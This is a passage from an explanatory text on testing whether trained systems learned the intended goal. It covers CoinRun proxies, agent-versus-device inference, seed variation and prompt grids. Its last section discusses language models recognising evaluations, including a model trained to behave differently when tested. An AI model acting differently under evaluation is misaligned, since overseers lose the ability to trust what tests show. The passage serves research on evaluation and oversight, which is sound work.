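The CoinRun agent's network produced a policy and a value estimate, and the value estimate guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues tested the two outputs separately to see what each had learned.

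The researchers tested the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel and found that it was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. However, such sensitivity maps are hard to interpret and do not rule out some influence from the coin.

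In the test with a permeable end wall, the value estimate typically peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. A policy that maximized this estimate would have stopped there, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 trials. If the trials were independent, the agent's true rate of stopping at such walls is unlikely to exceed about 3%.

The policy had therefore learned moving right as its proxy, while the value estimate had learned being at the wall. A plausible reason is that the value estimate predicts reward and the policy chooses actions. A nearby wall predicts that reward is coming soon, whereas moving right is a good action throughout the level. The wall was always to the right in training, so nothing forced the two to use the same proxy.

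A trainer who had looked only at the value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Conversely, a policy might pursue a proxy even if the value estimate had learned the intended target. Internal measurements can help a trainer choose what to test, but the trainer still has to observe what the system does.

### Comparing agents with devices

When a system achieves neither the intended target nor any listed proxy, it may be pursuing an unlisted goal, or no goal at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed distinguishing these cases by comparing two explanations of the system's behaviour. It could be an agent that acts to achieve a goal, or a device that follows fixed rules for responding to its inputs. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" and the rule "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple.

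Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. The test calculates

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where R is a possible goal, d is a possible device, and η is the probability given to each before seeing the behaviour. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent/(p_agent + p_device). Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward after a shift combined with p_agent greater than p_device on average. The likeliest goal is then the one with the highest p(τ | R) η(R).

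Suppose a mouse moves around a 20 × 20 grid, and each of the 400 squares is equally likely to be its goal. It takes n steps, each bringing it closer to the top right corner. An agent heading for the corner usually has two equally good moves, so it would take this path with probability (1/2)ⁿ, while a device that moves at random would take it with probability (1/4)ⁿ. If these are the only two explanations, the odds in favour of the agent are 2ⁿ/400. That is about 2.6 to 1 after ten steps and about 2,600 to 1 after 20, so a short path is only weak evidence for the agent.

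Langosco and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of path in a gridworld. The agents could make mistakes at an unknown rate, and each device could react only to the square in front of it.

| Behaviour | Reaches the goal | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | Yes | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralisation) | No, except by accident | 0.9999 |
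| Wanders at random unless it comes across a memorised path (capability failure) | Sometimes | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | Yes | 0.9999 |

The method classified the misgeneralising policy as an agent and found the device explanation about 14 times more likely for the capability failure. But the researchers scripted the paths instead of recording them from trained networks. The results show that the formula separates clear examples, but real systems may produce many unclear ones.

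The method also scales poorly, because someone has to calculate how an agent would pursue each possible goal. This is easy when each goal is a square on a small grid, but a goal in CoinRun could be almost any pattern in the images, and it is unclear what prior probability each pattern should have. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a newer measure and algorithms for calculating it, but tests them only in small experiments. It also addresses the problem that any behaviour fits some goal, such as the goal of doing exactly what the system did. The tester can avoid this problem by excluding goals that refer to the system's own actions.

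*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Orseau and colleagues would agree in part, since their probabilities depend on the observer's prior assumptions. A trainer usually doesn't have to settle whether an agent "really" has a goal, because scoring each listed proxy directly is enough to show that the agent runs past coins.

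### Repeating the training run

Testing one trained network does not show how another network trained by the same procedure would behave. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

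The difference can be far larger when a test targets a specific shortcut. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, from the same pretrained parameters, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. The copies got between 83.6% and 84.8% right on ordinary held-out sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the test was to recognise that sentences like "the doctor visited the lawyer" do not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

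*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. Copies that relied on word overlap and copies that used sentence structure lay in separate low-loss regions of parameter space. This suggests that the copies had learned different solutions, rather than the same one with varying amounts of noise.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in BERT's reliance on gender stereotypes. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They tested whether the models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and compared the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although their ordinary test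 scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built around a language model with 2 billion parameters. Across six runs with different seeds, word error rates had a spread of 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection. On a different collection, the spread was 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the new ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

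A larger and more varied training set made the recogniser's treatment of demographic groups more consistent between runs, but did not remove the variation. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not help. Ginjala and colleagues also show that the usual error bars can be too narrow. For the group with the highest error rate, the six runs differed by 4.68 points, while the interval from resampling one run's test recordings was 1.76 points wide. Testing one network on more examples narrows that interval without reducing the differences between networks.

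Larger language models may vary less between random seeds in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models pretrained with different seeds and found that the larger models' next-token predictions became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. But the BERT copies also agreed on most ordinary examples, so general agreement doesn't guarantee agreement on the cases that show which target was learned.

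Cost still limits how often researchers repeat runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested for emergent misalignment in eight open models with 13 datasets, but used only one seed for each of the 104 combinations. It acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates therefore leave out much of the variation between runs.

A trainer who does more runs is more likely to see rare failures. If a procedure produces a proxy-following network 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no such network is 80% with one run, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Repeated runs are most useful for judging a procedure, for example to decide whether raising α made a difference.

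A trainer has to test the exact checkpoint they plan to deploy, because networks trained the same way may generalise differently, as can neighbouring checkpoints from one run. If the trainer picks the best of several networks by their stress-test scores, the chosen network needs another test on new cases, because its first score was probably partly due to luck.

### Testing language models under many prompts

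For a language model, the prompt is one of the features to vary. A trainer can do this with a grid:

1. Choose a set of prompts and fine-tune a separate copy of the model under each.
2. Test every copy under every prompt, using the same new questions each time.
3. Record how often the behaviour appears, with one row for each training prompt and one column for each test prompt.

Zhao and colleagues built grids in which each row is a model fine-tuned with one prompt and each column is a test prompt. A behaviour that appears only where the two prompts match depends on the prompt, while one that appears across a whole row has spread to the other prompts. The amount of spread varied widely between rows. Someone with only one fine-tuned model can still fill in its row, which is the part that matters for deployment.

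The tests should include an empty prompt, the prompts planned for use, and some prompts that forbid the behaviour. Testing only under the training prompt can miss a complete failure under other prompts. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model that improved under one label and refused the same questions under another.

The grid also needs a row for the original model, which serves the same purpose as the invisible coin. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, it accepted 100% of them under a system prompt that told it to. But the original model accepted 76.1% under the same prompt, so most of that acceptance did not come from the training. The effect of training is much clearer without a system prompt, where the original model accepted none.

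### Untested proxies and recognised tests

Passing these tests rules out only the proxies that the tests separate from the intended target. Langosco and colleagues point out that other goals might also explain what their agents did. Surprising successes and failures that match no listed proxy are good sources of new candidates. The trainer can add these to the list and build new tests, but no fixed set of tests can cover every rule that fits the training data.

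A system's ability to recognise tests is a further problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest, so later models may do better.

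These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or whether they then behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an experiment in which a model was trained to behave differently in tests, so recognition can in principle affect behaviour. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

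Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it expects someone to judge it, or badly because it expects its actions in a simulation to have no consequences.

A system's behaviour may therefore depend on whether a situation looks like a test. A contrastive test would keep the task the same and change only the signs of testing, such as obviously invented names or an unusually tidy set of files. It is hard to know whether such changes have worked, because models may use signs that are not obvious to people. In Li and colleagues' experiments, which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed, mainly because of the model's style. A trainer can mix planned tests with records of real use, measure how well the system tells them apart, and rely less on good behaviour in the tests it recognises easily.
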